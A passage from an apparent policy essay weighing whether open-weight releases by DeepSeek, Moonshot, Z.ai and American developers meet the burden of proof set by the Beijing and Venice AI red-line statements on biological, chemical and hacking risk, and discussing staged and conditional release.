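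These benefits are real and matter in judging whether the red lines are wise, but they don't affect whether a release complies with them, because the Beijing statement has no exception for useful models. When someone finds a flaw in a published model, the developer also can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

Most of the developers, including DeepSeek, never signed the Beijing statement, so they can't be accused of hypocrisy for going against it. But their releases can still be inconsistent with the red lines, because the Beijing clauses apply to every AI system, whoever built it.

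### Arguments that it is inconsistent

The case against open release relies on the signatories' views about evidence:

1. Users can remove a published model's safeguards, so the public receives everything the model can do.
2. Nobody can take the weights back.
3. The signatories wanted developers to prove before release that a model would not cross the red lines, with stronger proof for models above an early-warning threshold.
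4. Chinese developers have published models above any reasonable threshold without that proof.
5. Therefore, those releases don't meet the signatories' standard.

CAISI accepts the first premise, and The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) bases a biosecurity argument on the first two. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

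The Counterfactual goes further and claims that extra training could make a model "dramatically more capable" in dangerous fields. So does a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*. OpenAI's worst-case study doesn't support this, because most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. But the first premise requires only that users get the abilities the model already has, and the evidence for that is strong.

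The second premise is true, but it justifies a delay only if someone can learn or fix something during it. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial needed eight weeks in a laboratory. The eleven days before Moonshot published K3's weights were too short for a comparable trial, so for biology the delay could have produced little more than benchmark scores.

The third premise comes directly from the Beijing and Venice statements. The Venice text, as IDAIS published it, requires developers to convince domestic authorities and also calls for independent audits before deployment, with access to a developer's staff, systems and records. UK AISI and CAISI had much less access when they tested K3.

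A Chinese developer that wanted to comply would have trouble finding the right authority to submit a safety case to. The obvious candidate is CnAISDA, the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear. This may excuse a developer for not submitting a safety case, but not for failing to publish one.

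The best objection to the argument is that the standard may be impossible to meet. A trial with 153 people couldn't rule out that AI doubles a novice's success in the laboratory. If developers had to rule that out with trials, they could never publish a strong model, even a harmless one.

In biology, developers can also meet the standard by showing that a model scores very low on a knowledge test, which is good evidence that it can't help much. O'Brien and colleagues' small models, trained on filtered data, scored that low even after considerable retraining. A developer that showed the same for a large model would come close to what the signatories asked for. Chinese developers don't appear to have tried this for biology.

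### What OpenAI's label for GPT-5 implies about DeepSeek

The hardest comparison for defenders of open release is with the precautions American companies took in mid-2025. In May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with additional protections against helping people obtain or build CBRN weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company was not sure the model needed this higher standard, and might relax it if further tests showed that the model was below the relevant threshold. OpenAI took a similar step in July, according to *ChatGPT agent*, its safety report on a product that can carry out tasks online.

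GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* confirms that the company treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the company defines High, and it called the decision precautionary. Several other leading companies have since added restrictions for the same reason, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026).

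In April 2026 DeepSeek published V4-Pro, which CAISI rated about level with GPT-5. OpenAI could put filters around GPT-5, but DeepSeek can't put filters around the copies of V4-Pro that other people run. The argument against the release is therefore:

1. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 would give novices serious help with biological weapons.
2. V4-Pro is about as capable as GPT-5.
3. Therefore, DeepSeek gave everyone a model for which nobody could rule out such help, without lasting protections.

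This is suggestive, but the second premise is about general ability. Natural science is one of five equally weighted subjects in CAISI's rating, and its questions mix biology with chemistry and physics. None of the tests covers virology or weapons, so V4-Pro could be poor at virology without lowering its rating. The closest evidence is from V4 Flash, which beat the median expert on molecular biology but scored well below K3. V4-Pro is a larger model in the same family and may do better.

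The first premise also has limits, because developers can apply a precautionary label before tests confirm the risk. The Counterfactual reports that Opus 4 multiplied people's performance by 2.53 in an Anthropic trial on acquiring bioweapons, and calls this enough to trigger the new protections. But Anthropic appears to have set the trial's threshold for significant additional risk at a factor of five, about twice the measured increase. Anthropic therefore acted because it was uncertain, before any trial had shown that a model crossed the threshold.

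The comparison therefore can't show that V4-Pro crosses the weapons red line, but it does show how differently the companies handled uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI could release their models behind protections and remove the protections later if they proved unnecessary. If they were too cautious, some researchers went without answers to legitimate questions for a while. DeepSeek can't correct the mistake if it was too relaxed, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

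DeepSeek could reply that the American companies were overcautious, and it may be right, but under the Venice standard it would have to provide the evidence. It also can't easily claim that its model was too weak to need a serious test, because V4-Pro was level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's own benchmark results, and both of those models are stronger than GPT-5.

### Biology, chemistry and hacking

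In biology, the releases fall short of the procedure the signatories endorsed, but nobody knows whether they cross the red line. The charge of inconsistency is most serious for Z.ai. It published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without any safeguard results of its own, two years after its chief executive signed a statement that put the burden of proof on developers. Although he signed as an individual, he runs the company that released the model.

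Hardly anyone has tested the released models for chemical weapons uplift, so whether the releases are consistent with the red lines in chemistry depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof. The Beijing signatories placed it on developers, who must show that a model doesn't cross the line, and the releases fail by that rule. They would pass if critics had to show that a model does cross it. The GPT-5 comparison adds little here, because OpenAI applied its label to biology and chemistry together but justified it by referring only to severe biological harm.

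Releases have come closest to crossing the red line on hacking, which K3 arguably crosses if a small company's losses count as "serious".

If K3 crossed the cyber red line, American models crossed it first, since four closed models already on sale had completed the same simulated attack. Access controls don't change this, because the clause concerns what a system can do. On a strict reading, the clause therefore counts against American developers more than Chinese ones. With open release, however, the developer can no longer limit who uses the ability.

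The comparison with GPT-5 is also better supported for hacking than for biology. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that V4-Pro placed between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's 70 narrow hacking tasks. This result roughly agrees with CAISI's general rating. Nobody has published a similar check for biology.

### American open-weight models

American developers also publish weights, and the same standard should apply to them. The table compares what five developers did on biological risk before or at release.

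| Model | Developer | Biological evidence from the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Tested after malicious fine-tuning and judged below High | OpenAI made the final judgement itself |
| Beam | Reflection AI (US) | Benchmarks and a 20-person trial | Risk rating relative to other open models |
| Llama 4 | Meta (US) | No public assessment against Meta's own safety framework | Outsiders can't check Meta's reasoning |
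| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | No safeguard results | Outsiders had to do the testing |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | None known | Outsiders had to do the testing |

OpenAI came closest to meeting the standard. It delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and examined what an attacker could turn the model into. But Petropoulos and colleagues point out that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules and without outside oversight. They also call its comparison with other available models "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

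Meta did no better than the Chinese companies. Özcan and colleagues found that it released Llama 4 without publicly assessing the models against its own framework, which doesn't commit Meta to disclose anything. The omission may have mattered less than it would for a stronger model, because Llama 4 disappointed users and the Venice scheme requires only limited testing for models below the early-warning thresholds.

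The developer's nationality makes no difference to the red lines, because an attacker would get the same help from an American model as from an equally capable Chinese one. Restricting only Chinese models, as Just Security's headline proposes, may make sense for protecting American data or industry, but it would address only part of the weapons problem.

### What Chinese signatories have said about open weights

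Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took their clearest position on open weights in the London Declaration of April 2026, which asked for tests and delays before the most capable models are released but did not ask for an end to open release. In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, the signatories also wanted authorities to examine the riskiest biological systems early, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

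The joint statement doesn't show how strongly either man feels about any one sentence in it. Speaking for himself, Zhang has called for research to define red lines and for "safety by design", according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but those remarks don't mention open weights.

Zeng Yi's public support for red lines doesn't show whether he supports or opposes open release either. On the website of the Global Call, AI Red Lines, he writes that red lines "need unity of knowing and acting", from both humans and AI.

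Fu Ying is the most favourable of the four to open release. She, Yao and Xue Lan are all prominent in CnAISDA, so the Chinese government probably hears both the safety case for openness and the warnings about it. The two can be reconciled more easily because Fu made her remark three weeks after DeepSeek published R1, while the London signatories were responding 14 months later to models that were much better at hacking. A developer could act on both views by publishing weaker models for everyone to inspect and holding back the strongest until outsiders have tested them.

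### Staged and conditional release

Most proposals for a compromise follow that pattern. The London signatories wanted security teams to receive strong hacking models early, so they could fix flaws before wider release. For biology, they suggested tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose stricter conditions for more capable models. In the riskiest fields, they would eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases.

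*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the November 2026 guidance by Concordia AI and Z.ai, has a similar structure. It applies the zones that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory devised in 2025 to open release. Under this guidance, developers should restrict or stage release in the yellow zone and suspend or postpone it in the red zone. The Counterfactual instead proposes measures for the American government, nearly all of which would apply only if officials first concluded, for example after standardised tests, that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk.

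These plans work only if a bad result can stop the next stage. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot published K3's weights and a technical report after the outside test. Moonshot kept to the release date it had announced beforehand. According to Clark, UK AISI had planned its fuller comparison of K3 with closed models for after the weights became public. That comparison could not have changed the decision to release them.

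Developers could fix this by giving testers the weights privately a few months before public release. China's draft export rules might make this harder, because sending the weights to one foreign recipient would normally require an ordinary licence. The exception for joint research could cover a foreign safety institute, but the ministry would need to make that clear.

The right form of restraint also differs by subject. Delaying a model's release helps against hacking because software companies can repair flaws within weeks or months. It helps less against biological attacks because better DNA screening, vaccines and disease monitoring take years to build. Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A sensible policy would therefore delay the release of models that are strong at hacking and filter biology out of the training data for open models. There is too little evidence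 to choose an approach for chemistry. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes work with expert bodies such as the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which already reviews how new technologies affect the chemical weapons treaties.

Semafor argues that a ban on Chinese open models would be impossible to enforce and that governments should prepare for a world in which powerful models are free. This is a good objection to banning downloads, because nobody can police every copy of a file. It is much weaker against staged release, which happens before the copies exist. Governments would still need to prepare, since people keep the models they already have.

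But a single company can't make staged release work alone. As Özcan and colleagues note, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If Moonshot held back a model for six months, it would lose customers, and the public would gain little if Z.ai published an equally capable one in the meantime. The thresholds therefore have to bind all the leading developers. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the United States and China both have reason to cooperate because a pathogen made with an open model would threaten people in both countries. He proposes starting with shared intelligence on biological threats and common standards for screening what private laboratories make. Neither step would require the two governments to agree on which models to publish.
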